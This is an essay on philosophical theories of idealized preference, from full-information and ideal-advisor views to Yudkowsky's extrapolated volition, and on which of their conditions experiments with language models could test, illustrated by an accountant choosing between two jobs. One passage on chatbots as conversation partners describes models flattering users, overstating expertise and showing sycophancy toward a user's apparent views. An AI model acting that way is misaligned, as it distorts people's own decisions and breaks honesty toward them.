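# Which idealizations of preference can be tested with language models

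## Theories that define value by what an idealized person would want

In moral philosophy and welfare economics, an idealized preference is what a person would prefer under better conditions than their actual ones. They might have more information, reflect for longer, remove contradictions among their wants, or give other people's interests the same weight as their own. These changes to a person's situation or mind are called idealizing conditions. Many theories give more weight to preferences that meet them, and some define what is good for a person, or what is morally right, by the preferences that would result.

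Philosophers have mostly only imagined these conditions. Researchers can now try out some of them with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can predict how a person would choose with more information, inform people or argue with them, and answer questions about its own preferences. Whether any of these uses tests a given theory depends on what the theory requires.

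### Wants that rest on mistakes

These theories respond to the familiar problem that getting what one wants can turn out badly. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, which would not benefit her because, unknown to her, the two are incompatible and the marriage is doomed. He also imagines having no desire for pineapple because he has never tasted it, although he would love the taste and so benefit from eating it. Sobel concludes that informed desires seem to have a better claim than actual ones to determine what is good for a person.

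Sobel defends subjectivism about well-being, the view that a person's having the right sort of desire for a thing makes it good for her. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) formulate the simplest version as the claim that one state of affairs is better for a person than another if and only if she prefers it, all things considered. They list three standard objections. First, some preferences, such as those behind a gift to charity, do not seem to concern the person's own well-being. Second, some preferences rest on misinformation. For example, a man prefers to leave home at six because he wrongly believes he must do so to catch the seven o'clock train, when leaving at half past six would do. Third, preferences can run in a circle, as when someone prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream.

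The usual repair is to count only preferences about one's own life, and only those the person would have if informed and consistent. Greaves and Lederman add a restriction that matters a good deal for test design. The conditions may not include a prior judgment about what is worth wanting, such as that a life spent counting blades of grass is worthless, because the account would then rely on some other theory of the good.

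An example helps show how the theories differ. Ruth, an accountant, has offers from a consultancy in the capital and from the water company in her home town. She wants the consultancy job, which pays a third more and is at a firm whose name impresses her friends. She does not know that the consultancy's accountants work most weekends, and she has not worked out that rent in the capital would use up the extra pay.

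Consistency alone puts little constraint on Ruth's preference between two options, because preferences can form a circle only among three or more. If she could also stay in her present job, she might prefer the consultancy to the water company, the water company to staying, and staying to the consultancy. No ranking of the three fits those preferences. To be consistent, she would have to give up at least one of them, but the consistency condition doesn't determine which.

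### Informed, careful and calm preferences

A full-information theory says that a person's good is what she would want, or want for herself, if she were fully informed. As Sobel describes it, such a theory starts with the person as she is and improves only her information about the world and about what it would be like to live through each option. John Stuart Mill inspired the approach with his test of competent judges, under which only the preferences of people fully acquainted with both alternatives count. Sobel names Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi, John Rawls and Peter Railton among those who later endorsed or developed such accounts, though they did not all idealize in the same way.

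Harsanyi's *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true preferences, which she would have if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Each of these conditions could change Ruth's mind separately. If she had all the facts, she would know about the weekends. If she reasoned carefully, she would subtract the rent from the salary, which she could do with what she already knows. Her state of mind matters if she is choosing on the evening after a quarrel with her present boss, when any job far away looks attractive. Harsanyi still insists that a person's own wants are the final criterion of what is good for her, a principle he calls preference autonomy. On this principle, to say that Ruth wants something bad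 for her is to say that it conflicts with what she wants at some deeper level.

Harsanyi returned to the subject in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) and conceded that nobody can observe informed preferences directly. They are theoretical constructs, whereas actual preferences show in what people choose and say. Some informed preferences are still easy to infer. A man with pneumonia who asks for an ineffective drug would ask for the effective one if he knew the medical facts. In the less tidy case of addiction, Harsanyi takes an addict's informed preference to be whatever he decides after careful reflection, whether that is to quit or to continue. A decision to quit counts however often he gives in to the urge, provided he shows that he is serious by, for example, seeking medical help. Harsanyi also discounts what he calls spurious preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion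 to wash his hands, or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. Ruth's liking for an impressive employer might be of this last sort, and she may not be able to tell.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed testing desires with a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett describes it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person confronts a desire with relevant information by bringing that information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible, and at an appropriate time. Brandt kept only the parts of actual therapies that work through facts and logic. He excluded the prestige of other people, evaluative language, external reward and punishment, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because any of them could introduce values. A desire is irrational if it would not survive the procedure, and rational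 otherwise. Brandt accepted that a desire therefore counts as rational if it was learned so early and so firmly that no information can shift it. Sennett considers this result a serious mistake.

Brandt was mainly interested in desires for things wanted for their own sake. Ruth's wish for the consultancy as a source of money is a simple case because it disappears once she does the sums. Her wish to impress her friends is harder. Under Brandt's procedure, she would repeatedly picture in detail, at moments when the offer tempts her, how rarely those friends would think about her employer. The procedure doesn't allow anyone she admires to tell her what to conclude, or anyone at all to call the wish shallow.

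Brandt's condition is the closest of these to an experimental protocol, since it specifies what to present, how to present it and what to keep out. What it keeps out is close to manipulation, which is influence that changes a view by deceiving a person or bypassing their judgment instead of giving them reasons they can assess. But it also excludes evaluative language that isn't manipulative. For example, it would exclude a friend frankly telling Ruth that the job would be a waste of her talent, which few people would call manipulation.

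Operationalizing a condition means replacing it with an intervention that someone can carry out and a response that someone can measure. Sobel, for example, compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The tester cleanses the taster's palate between flavours, keeps her equally hungry for each, varies the order so that a trace of toothpaste does not spoil whatever comes first, and runs the test double-blind. These steps are meant to give the taster a more accurate idea of what eating each flavour is like, without favouring any of them. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning justifies idealizing desires in general. Jobs are also harder to test this way than ice cream, because Ruth cannot sample ten years at the consultancy, forget them, and then sample ten years at the water company.

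### What the informed self would want for the actual self

A fully informed person does not need the same things as the rest of us. A post that crazy88 co-wrote for the forum LessWrong gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. Looking up the times would be good for him, but his fully informed self would not want to look them up, because he already knows them. Several philosophers have therefore asked what the informed self would advise, rather than what he would want for himself. On this view, a person's good is whatever an improved version of that person, called the ideal advisor, would want for the actual person.

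Railton developed an influential version in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, circumstances and history. He calls this idealized person A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make matters worse, and that clear fluids would soon help, though Lonnie would not enjoy them much. He would therefore want Lonnie to want the clear fluids. Railton adds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to want them. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus wants this.

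Ruth-Plus, with her unlimited powers, would presumably find both accounting jobs tedious, but that has no bearing on what Ruth should do. Her advice depends on facts about Ruth, who finds it hard to refuse overtime and gets restless in quiet offices. She might well advise Ruth to spend a day at each office before deciding, although she has nothing left to find out herself. An experimenter can therefore get different answers from a well-informed person by asking "what would you choose?" and "what would you want for yourself as you were an hour ago?"

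In two footnotes, Railton anticipates problems with measuring such preferences. Giving a person the information and abilities of A+ may disturb the psychology one hopes to observe, and even reflecting on one's preferences tends to alter the preferences one expresses. He also suggests that one could get from A to A+ through many small changes of belief, each with a fairly predictable effect on desire, provided that their order makes no difference to the result. He admits that this is a big "if". When the condition fails, the result is order dependence, meaning that the final preference depends on the order in which the person encounters information, arguments or speakers. If Ruth ends up preferring the water company when she hears about the weekends first, but the consultancy when she hears about the training budget first, "what Ruth would want if informed" does not yet pick out a single preference.

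### Moral rightness and the impartial observer

Whether taking the consultancy job would be good for Ruth is a separate question from whether it would be right. Suppose she has told the water company that she will work there, and the company has turned away another applicant. More information about rents and weekends will not settle whether it would be right for her to take the consultancy job instead.

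Harsanyi marks the difference by giving each person two sets of preferences. Heath (1988) explains that personal preferences may give particular weight to a person's own interests and those of people close to them, while moral preferences come from a serious attempt to weigh everyone's interests equally. More information and more careful reasoning do not turn personal preferences into moral ones. Harsanyi allows that a sadistic or envious preference may pass every test for being a person's true preference, and he uses a separate rule to exclude such preferences from his measure of social welfare.

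Ideal observer theory makes impartiality part of the idealized person. According to this theory, moral claims describe how a fully informed, impartial and calm observer would react. Roderick Firth gave the standard modern statement in 1952, with six conditions:

- The observer knows all the non-ethical facts. Knowledge of the ethical facts would make the definition circular.
- The observer imagines all these facts vividly and at once, including what each outcome would be like for the people in it.
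- The observer is disinterested, with no stake of their own and no favourites.
- The observer is dispassionate, so that anger or affection towards particular people does not colour the reaction.
- The observer's reactions are consistent with each other.
- In every other respect the observer is a normal human being.

Such an observer would picture the rejected applicant's disappointment as vividly as Ruth's hopes, and would have no reason to prefer her to him. Firth remarked that any plausible description of an ideal observer would be a partial description of God. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe quotes this remark as a reason for wanting a more modest observer, since it is unclear how anyone could know a godlike being's reactions or why they should bind us.

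Ben-Moshe starts from Adam Smith's impartial spectator, whom people construct from ordinary experience. They notice that others judge them and learn to see themselves as those others do. Some of these judges turn out to be ignorant of the facts or to have a stake in the outcome, so people imagine a bystander who knows the facts and has no stake. A spectator built this way may still share the prejudices of his society. A slaveholder, for example, could weigh the interests of all slaveholders equally while ignoring those of slaves. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a further stage in which the spectator takes everyone into account, because only such a spectator can judge the society's own standards.

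Rawls described a procedure that needs no perfect observer at all. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he starts with a person's considered judgments about cases, leaving aside those she makes hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when she stands to gain. She looks for principles that would account for these judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever seems less credible, and she goes back and forth in this way until they agree, a state that Rawls calls reflective equilibrium. Ruth might begin with the principle that people must keep their word and the judgment that an applicant may withdraw at any time before signing a contract. She could reconcile them by deciding that one's word binds once somebody has acted on it. The applicant whom the water company turned away then becomes the fact that matters. Another person, starting from other judgments, could arrive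 at a different equilibrium. (Rawls's account of a person's own good is a separate part of the book, and resembles the full-information theories: it is the plan of life that she would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts.)

### Extrapolated volition as a procedure

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) came to idealized preferences through an engineering problem, which was to find a goal that programmers could safely give to an AI far more capable than people. He proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would wish under better conditions. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfill his request without helping him.

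The full proposal is based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more the people they wished they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of what Fred wants. The proposal also requires that people had "grown up farther together", because a person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would not develop as people do. The AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree, and a strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity may outweigh a weak, confused wish held by 60%.

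Yudkowsky also introduces three quantities that describe how far one can trust an extrapolation, and these are more useful for experiments. Spread is unpredictability, as when some likely future Ruths choose the consultancy and others the water company. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would regret either job as soon as she had taken it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. Ruth would accept at once that she would choose differently if she knew about the weekends, so the distance is short. Persuading her that in twenty years she will care little about money would take far more argument, and some extrapolated wishes would baffle her. Yudkowsky holds that people who try to help their friends should stay within short distances, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision.

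The LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author distinguishes defining a person's good from finding out what it is, which matters for any experiment in this field. A philosopher who defines a person's good by what an ideal advisor would want needs a definition that gives a plausible answer in every case. Extrapolated volition, as they read it, is a way of finding out what is good for a person, so it only has to be accurate enough. A reply beneath the post describes how a machine might do this by building a model that predicts how a person decides, replacing the person's mistaken beliefs in the model with true ones, and running the decision again.

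### Language models as simulators, partners and subjects

A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training makes it follow instructions and hold a conversation. A user supplies a text, called the prompt, and the model continues it. The software usually picks each piece partly at random from those the model rates as likely, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

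Researchers give a model a persona by describing a person in the prompt and instructing the model to answer as that person would. The description may give only an age, an occupation and a political party, or it may include a long interview. The model then produces an answer that someone fitting the description would plausibly give. It has no other information about Ruth, so if she differs from other accountants in ways the description omits, its answer may suit them better than her.

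A model given a persona can simulate a person. Researchers ask the simulated Ruth which job she wants, tell her the facts about weekends and rent, and ask again. The difference between her stated preferences before and after is a predicted preference shift, which must be checked against real people. The advantage of simulation is that researchers can restart the simulated Ruth as often as they like and give her the same facts in every order, whereas the real Ruth can learn about the weekends for the first time only once. This makes it feasible to test Railton's conditional about what a person would want if fully informed.

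When the real Ruth talks to a chatbot about her two offers, the model is her conversation partner, and the preferences that shift are her own. The chatbot can supply facts, check her arithmetic or ask what she would advise a friend to do. It can also influence her in ways Brandt wanted to exclude, by flattering her or sounding more expert than it is. Language models also tend to agree with what their users seem to believe, which is known as sycophancy. If Ruth sounds enthusiastic about the consultancy, the chatbot may give her better arguments for a choice she has not examined.

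Researchers can test the model itself by asking what it prefers, or how it judges a moral case, and then giving it reasons to reconsider. Consistency is the easiest condition to examine this way, because a researcher can give a model thousands of paired options and look for circles like the one with pie, cake and ice cream. Each pair is presented in a new conversation so that no answer influences the next. Even perfectly consistent answers would not settle whether they express preferences in the sense that Harsanyi or Railton had in mind.

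## Which idealizing conditions can be tested: the philosophical arguments

Suppose Ruth, the accountant with two job offers, learns about the weekend work at the consultancy and now prefers the water company. This shows that information can shift a preference, but not that the new preference is better or that she would keep it if she knew everything else. Researchers who run experiments on idealized preferences have to decide beforehand which of these claims they are testing.

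The four requirements below come from an independent analysis of what experiments need in general, not from the philosophers who proposed the idealizing conditions, who were not designing experiments.

- The experimenter can deliver the condition in steps. Ruth can learn one fact about the consultancy, then five, then twenty, and the experimenter can compare a larger dose with a smaller one.
- The experimenter measures the same response before and after. Some people answer differently when they merely hear a question twice, so a comparison group has to answer twice without learning anything in between.
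- Some possible result would count against the claim. "Accountants who learn about the weekends will want the job less" fails if they learn about the weekends and want it just as much. "Ruth would choose well if she were informed enough" cannot fail, because one can always blame a bad choice on a missing fact.
- Success has a standard other than the answer the experimenter hopes for. An experimenter who believes that people should live near their families may not count every move towards the water company as an improvement.

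### Conditions that an experimenter can supply

Correcting a false belief meets these requirements most easily. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants to mix petrol with tonic and drink it because he thinks it is gin. An experimenter can tell him it is petrol, then ask what he believes and whether he still wants to drink it. If he now believes it is petrol and no longer wants it, his wish depended on the mistake. If he believes it is petrol and wants it anyway, the wish had some other source. If he doesn't believe the experimenter, the intervention has failed and the claim remains untested. Asking only about the wish would not distinguish the last two cases.

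Giving people more information is harder, because someone has to choose the information. Tyndal, in *Moderate Idealization and Information Acquisition Responsibilities*, raises this problem for philosophers who imagine people as somewhat better informed rather than fully informed. One of them, Gerald Gaus, says that a person has a reason to do something if a "respectable amount" of good reasoning with the available information would lead her to it. He remarks on how many reasons a person has after twenty minutes on the medical website WebMD. Tyndal objects that Gaus never specifies which information counts as available. People readily say that someone had a reason to act if the information was in a letter she had left unopened, but less readily if she would have had to attend a public lecture on estate planning to get it.

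An experimenter cannot avoid Tyndal's question, because "informed" participants have in practice read a finite list of facts. Twelve true statements about rents and weekends that leave out the consultancy's training budget would probably turn most accountants against the job. One safeguard is to let each employer supply half of the list and to fix the list before anyone answers. The result then supports a claim about what Ruth prefers given those facts, which is narrower than a claim about what she would prefer if informed.

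An experimenter testing longer reflection can control the time and instructions people get, but not what they do with them. Tyndal's discussion shows how easily reflection gets mixed up with information. Gaus imagines a man with no reason to cross a bridge that looks unsafe, and then supposes that the man is a civil engineer who has just finished a study showing that it is much safer than it looks. Gaus presents this as an example of deliberation, but Tyndal points out that the change comes mostly from the new facts. If an experimenter gives Ruth a week to think and she telephones a former employee of the consultancy, the experiment also mixes reflection with new information. To separate the two better, the experimenter can have her write for twenty minutes about what she already knows, while a comparison group writes about something unrelated. With a language model, researchers can ask for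 a longer written argument before the answer and leave the facts in the prompt unchanged.

To test consistency, the experimenter shows Ruth that her preferences run in a circle and asks her to revise them. Her removing the circle is a poor measure of success, because the experimenter asked her to do it. Asking her about the same pairs a month later, in a different order, is more informative. If she repeats her revised answers, she has probably settled on them. If the circle has returned, or she now avoids it by changing a different preference, she may have revised her answers only to oblige the experimenter.

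Swapping roles is a way to approach impartiality. Ruth first judges, as herself, whether an applicant who has given her word may still withdraw. She then judges the same case as the applicant whom the water company turned away, and as the manager who has to fill the post. If her verdict changes with the role, she is not yet impartial about this question, and if it still changes after much practice, the exercise has not worked. Either verdict, "she may withdraw" or "she may not", meets the standard if Ruth holds to it in every role. The weakness of this test is that the experimenter chooses the roles and may leave out someone the question affects. The slaveholders in Ben-Moshe's example could swap roles with one another indefinitely without considering a slave's position.

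### Vividness, calm and first-hand acquaintance

Henry Sidgwick, whom Sobel quotes, wanted the person to have "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting what she desires. Sobel notes that Williams requires only that she have no false beliefs, and that David Lewis requires only that she imagine the options accurately. Williams's condition is the easiest of the three to test experimentally, because the other two depend on what the person imagines.

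Experimenters have only proxies for vividness, such as photographs, recordings and instructions to picture a scene in detail, and a vivid image can sway a person whether or not it is accurate. A film of accountants at their desks at midnight might put Ruth off the consultancy even if it showed the worst night of the year. Asking her whether she could picture the job clearly would not reveal the error.

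Calm has proxies too. The experimenter can wait until the morning after the quarrel, or until Ruth's pulse has slowed. But a slow pulse is also compatible with resignation, so it doesn't show that she is in the state of mind Harsanyi called most conducive to rational choice. For a simulated Ruth, the experimenter adds a sentence to the prompt saying that she is calm. The effect of adding it shows how the model predicts calm people would answer.

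First-hand acquaintance is easy to supply when the option is small, such as tasting pineapple for the first time. For a way of life, the nearest substitutes are a short trial and the testimony of people who live that way. Sobel defends testimony by pointing out that visitors to a town ask locals with similar tastes which restaurants are good. He thinks it would be strange to refuse to ask because the resulting desires might seem alien. An experimenter can measure how well testimony substitutes for experience by asking accountants who joined the consultancy last year what it is like, passing their answers to this year's recruits, and checking a year later how well the answers matched the recruits' own experience.

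Nobody can supply full information, even approximately, because nobody can tell whether a list of facts and experiences is complete. An experimenter can observe that Ruth's preference stays the same from the tenth fact to the twentieth, but a twenty-first fact could still change it, for example that the consultancy is about to go bankrupt.

Experiments also can't settle whether idealized preferences have authority, that is, whether they determine what is good for a person. Two philosophers could accept every measurement of what Ruth would want if informed and still disagree about whether the water company would be better for her. One might think that her actual wants decide the matter, and the other that friendship and achievement are good for people whatever they want. Experiments can still affect the dispute indirectly. If they showed that there is no stable fact about what people would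 want under better conditions, theories that define a person's good by that fact would often give no answer.

### Comparing lives from a single standpoint

Several philosophers have argued, without any experiments, that there is no such fact. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the full-information approach "unworkable", although he has since defended its rationale. As crazy88 and a co-author explain, his argument depends on the claims that some lives can be judged only by living them and that living one life can leave a person unable to live another without bias. In Sobel's example, someone who has already had many kisses can no longer find out what this one would have been like as a first kiss. An advisor who tried out Ruth's possible lives one after another would therefore get a distorted impression of all but the first.

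Sobel considers giving the advisor amnesia after each life and restoring all the memories at the end, but he doubts that this would help. The person who finally remembers a life may be too different from the one who lived it to judge it properly. For example, if Ruth also remembers thirty years as a currency trader, she might find her thirty years as a village organist unbearably slow, although she was content at the time. The process might also drive her mad. One could stipulate that the advisor stays sane, but perhaps anyone who did would be too unlike Ruth to speak for her.

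Experimenters call the first difficulty a carry-over effect, and for small goods they have remedies, such as cleansing the palate. For careers they could assign different people to different jobs, but then no one has lived both lives, and each group rates its own life by its own standards. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that this is not a problem, because how a person would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to how good that life is for her, and what counts is how she feels about it while leading it. The paper also recommends rejecting the idea that preferences between two lives determine which is better. If that is right, asking informed people which job they prefer measures the wrong thing, and experimenters should ask people in each job how they feel about it.

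Language models offer something close to Sobel's amnesia, because a new conversation normally begins without any memory of earlier ones. Researchers could have one simulated Ruth describe ten years at the consultancy, have another describe ten years at the water company, and give both descriptions to a third. Sobel's objection applies to the third Ruth. She has to rank lives that she knows only from descriptions, and her ranking may depend on which of them is better written. (None of the three has lived anything, so even the descriptions are predictions about what such years would be like.)

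Sobel also points out that people change over time. An informed Ruth of thirty and an informed Ruth of sixty might give conflicting advice. Choosing one looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires some way to weigh one against the other. crazy88 and the co-author propose estimating what a person values with a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its members are many simulated versions of the person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, who vote and trade. No member lives more than one life, so nobody needs amnesia. Both writers acknowledge that no member could compare her life with all the others from experience, and that choosing members at random might produce "a vote by the mad". Someone also has to choose the voting rule, so researchers who built such a parliament would have to try several rules and report whether the advice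 changed.

The parliament does not clearly deal with Sobel's last objection, that the advisor might come to despise the person she advises. Having known a far better existence, she might see Ruth's life much as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that Ruth would be better off dead. She would be judging the life by its distance from hers, not by how good it is for Ruth. A much milder version could occur in an ordinary experiment if Ruth watched a film about a celebrated architect and then rated both accounting jobs lower than before, without having learned anything about either. It therefore helps to collect ratings as well as rankings. If every rating falls by about the same amount and the ranking stays the same, the film has probably changed her standard of comparison.

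One reply to Sobel accepts most of this but denies that it matters. In *Against utilitarianism*, written for the forum LessWrong, gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument and finds a premise that the judge of lives must never make a mistake. He argues that this demands too much, since one could devise cases that would defeat any moral system. For example, a case might require predicting whether a certain computer program will ever stop, and no general method can do that for every program. If the judge may err, it may also have incomplete information and need not live every life. Mark Murphy, whom gwern quotes, likewise suggests that a theory with a more modest information condition might escape the criticism. Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives two at a time and awarding points, which he expects to produce an accurate ranking, if not a perfectly precise one. Anton Tupa thinks that a judge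 who knew enough facts about a life could assess it without ever taking the point of view of the person living it.

These replies suit experimenters, who can only approximate anyway. But anyone who says that a procedure is accurate enough needs to estimate how much its results differ from the correct answer, and it is far from obvious what that answer would be here.

### Whether the informed self is still the person

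Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) questions whether the advisor's wishes would have any bearing on the actual person. In a review of the article, Norlin (1995) illustrates Rosati's argument with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how this makes them feel, her advisor must be able to empathize with them, and so would probably want her to stop. The woman has no such empathy and may not care what an empathetic version of herself wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary self obsessed with it would order the chocolate pie.

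Rosati also doubts that a single advisor could appreciate all the options. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't change one's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness means deciding which sensibilities to develop, and fully appreciating each life takes a particular kind of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that this is a vexing problem, but not that such an advisor is impossible.

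According to Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Rosati thinks that if something is good for a person, learning that she would want it under ideal conditions should move her to some degree, even if the thing itself doesn't appeal to her. It may not move her if she thinks that the informed advisor is "not really her". Rosati is unsure how strong this objection is. She allows that the advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the advisor addresses the concerns that made the person seek a wider view.

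Norlin replies that Rosati's arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about the options. A theory could instead appeal to everything the person herself is capable of knowing. Rosati might accept such a theory, since under the "ordinary optimal conditions" she describes, a person is not upset and has whatever information is available. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers a related charge, that full-information theories identify people with their present motives and so cannot help them decide what kind of person to become. He replies that a person's motives include her ideals, so if the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, the empathetic advisor's advice reflects something she already cares about.

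An experiment that gives Ruth twenty facts doesn't turn her into someone else, so Rosati's objection doesn't directly undermine it. The objection is more serious for larger changes, such as a simulation that adds twenty years of experience to a persona. Norlin declines to discuss whether real people would care what their advisors wanted, because he considers it an empirical question. An experimenter could investigate it by telling Ruth only that a better-informed version of her would choose the water company and asking whether this affects her, then giving her the reasons and asking again. If only the reasons move Ruth, she cares little about what her informed self prefers, apart from the facts behind that preference. If the prediction alone moves her, she may be deferring to a machine she considers an expert.

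Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) raises more practical doubts. By gwern's account, Loeb largely agrees with Sobel but stresses that learning enough would take lifetimes, and that judgments about what is good may keep changing as more information comes in. Loeb also rejects limiting the information to the science of a person's own day, because what is good for her would then depend implausibly on when she lived. Gwern replies that these are human limits, which a powerful enough mind would not share, and he dismisses appeals to the laws of psychology because physics allows many kinds of mind besides ours. His reply may save the definition, but experiments on people have to work within human limits. An experimenter can at least show where her procedure stopped and whether preferences were still changing then.

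Shemmer raises a problem that affects how experimenters word their questions. Railton asks what the informed self would want the actual self to want, but people can want things for others without wishing them well. In Shemmer's example, John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, which would be good for John. If an informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard labour for the actual self, that would show only that he perversely wanted the actual self to suffer. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which the theory was supposed to define. When an experimenter asks an informed participant "what would you want for yourself as you were an hour ago?", the participant has to apply a standard of her own. She may consider what would make her earlier self happiest, most successful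 or most like her present self. The experimenter can ask which standard she used, and should expect participants to differ.

### Enoch's watch and Sobel's ice cream

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks why anyone who thinks desires make things good should want to improve those desires first. As Sobel explains, Enoch compares desires to a watch. It makes sense to clean a watch and charge its battery because the time does not depend on the watch, and a better watch shows it more reliably. If the watch itself determined the time, then in Enoch's words "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", and nobody would have a reason to repair it.

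This leads to a dilemma. If a person's actual desires determine what is good for her, the theory doesn't have to justify idealizing them, but it gives the wrong answer for the woman who longs to marry her incompatible sweetheart. If her idealized desires determine it, the answers are more plausible, but the obvious reason for idealizing is that it helps people detect what is good for them. That reason assumes that some things are good for people independently of what they desire, which the theory denies. Enoch also considers two other defenses, that idealization gives the right answers and that it matches how people justify their choices, and finds neither sufficient. He allows that a philosopher who openly sets out to revise our ordinary idea of value is in a better position. Sobel observes that many of the best-known defenders of idealization presented their theories that way.

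Sobel answered in 2009 that there are independent facts to detect, but they are facts about what the options would be like. The designer of the ice-cream test can improve the taster's impressions without assuming that one flavour is the right one to like, or knowing which will win. A desire that rests on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing as it really is, as when the woman wants to marry the man she imagines. Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose full information to get the answers they wanted, since critics constantly complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want.

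In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch replied to Sobel and objected that such theories privilege some of our responses over others. The two positions suggest different experiments, whichever is right about the definition of a person's good.

An experimenter who treats informed preferences as a more accurate guide to what is good for people needs an independent measure of that good to check them against. She might use applicants' satisfaction with their jobs two years later, and report that informed applicants more often choose jobs they turn out to like. This finding would be useful, but she would be assuming that satisfaction is what is good for people, and someone who defines a person's good by her informed preferences could reject the comparison. Without some independent measure, the experimenter can report that information changed people's choices, but not that it improved them.

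Sobel's answer suggests another standard, the accuracy of the person's picture of her options. The experimenter asks Ruth to predict how many weekends she would work, how much money she would have left each month and how tired she would be on a Friday evening. People who took such jobs then report what happened. If a procedure brings Ruth's predictions closer to the reports, it has improved her understanding, and the experimenter accepts whichever preference follows. To keep the test double-blind, the people who choose the materials and score the predictions should not know which job the materials favour.

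This standard also helps separate better judgment from noise and manipulation. If Ruth's preference shifts and her predictions improve, the shift may well be a response to the facts. If her preference shifts back and forth between repeated questions while her predictions stay the same, it is probably noise. If a recruiter's speech makes her much keener on the consultancy without improving her predictions, we have reason to suspect manipulation. This doesn't prove manipulation, because a preference can also change for good reasons unrelated to forecasts. For example, Ruth might decide that she ought to keep her word to the water company.

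Disappointment is another possible measure. Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, holds that people's disappointment at getting what they thought they wanted is a sign that they never wanted it for its own sake. The sign is not conclusive, since Ruth might also be disappointed because she was tired or the firm had changed. But disappointment is easy to observe, and an experimenter can compare how often it occurs among people who chose with the extra information and people who chose without it.

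### Whether different routes lead to the same preference

Ruth could learn from accurate forecasts what each job is like, but not how to weigh money against time or which method to use to decide. She could fill in a spreadsheet, sleep on it, or talk it over with her mother, and each method might lead her to choose a different job.

It is hard to say which method produces Ruth's idealized preference. The facts about the jobs don't single one out. Her present opinion about how to decide might, but she may not have a settled one, and it seems odd to treat that opinion as beyond correction when all her others are open to revision. Appealing to the method she would choose if idealized is circular, because someone would first have to choose how to idealize her. Her approval afterwards is too weak a test, because successful brainwashing also leaves people glad that it happened. So if participants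 say they are pleased with how their views have changed, an experimenter should not take that as evidence that they now judge better.

Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions with different arguments. In 1988 David Velleman argued that a person would have to be altered a good deal before she could know everything, and that different alterations might leave her with different desires. Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that theories of this kind generate too many ideal selves to give a person determinate guidance. According to Tyndal, Gaus denies that even full rationality would guarantee agreement among people or settle what any one of them has reason to do.

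No experiment can show which method has authority. But the choice would matter much less if every reasonable method led Ruth to the same job. Whether they do is a factual question, which can be divided into two hypotheses.

The convergence hypothesis is that different routes of reflection, such as private reading, group discussion and argument with an opponent, lead the same person to the same preference. The order-independence hypothesis is that the sequence of steps within a single route makes no difference. If it holds, Ruth is exactly as likely to choose the consultancy whether she learns first about the weekends or about the training budget. Railton called this condition a big "if". Order independence can hold when convergence fails. For example, the order of facts in a document might make no difference to Ruth's conclusion, but she might reach one conclusion from reading and another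 from discussion.

Testing every order is feasible only for short lists. Five facts can be arranged in 120 orders, and ten facts in more than 3.6 million, so researchers with longer lists have to test a random sample of orders. They must also allow for answers that vary by chance. If a model playing Ruth chooses the consultancy in 60 of 100 runs with one order and in 63 of 100 with another, two sets of runs with the same order could easily differ by as much.

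With real people, the average can hide the effect of order. Suppose that half of a group of 100 applicants are swayed by whatever they hear first and the other half by whatever they hear last. If they hear about the weekends first and the training budget second, the first half choose the water company and the second half the consultancy. If the order is reversed, the two halves swap, and each job still gets 50 applicants. The group result looks independent of order, although every applicant would have chosen differently in the other order. Researchers cannot rule this out by testing each real applicant in both orders, because the applicant would already know the facts the second time. They can test each simulated applicant in both orders, but the result describes only the simulation.

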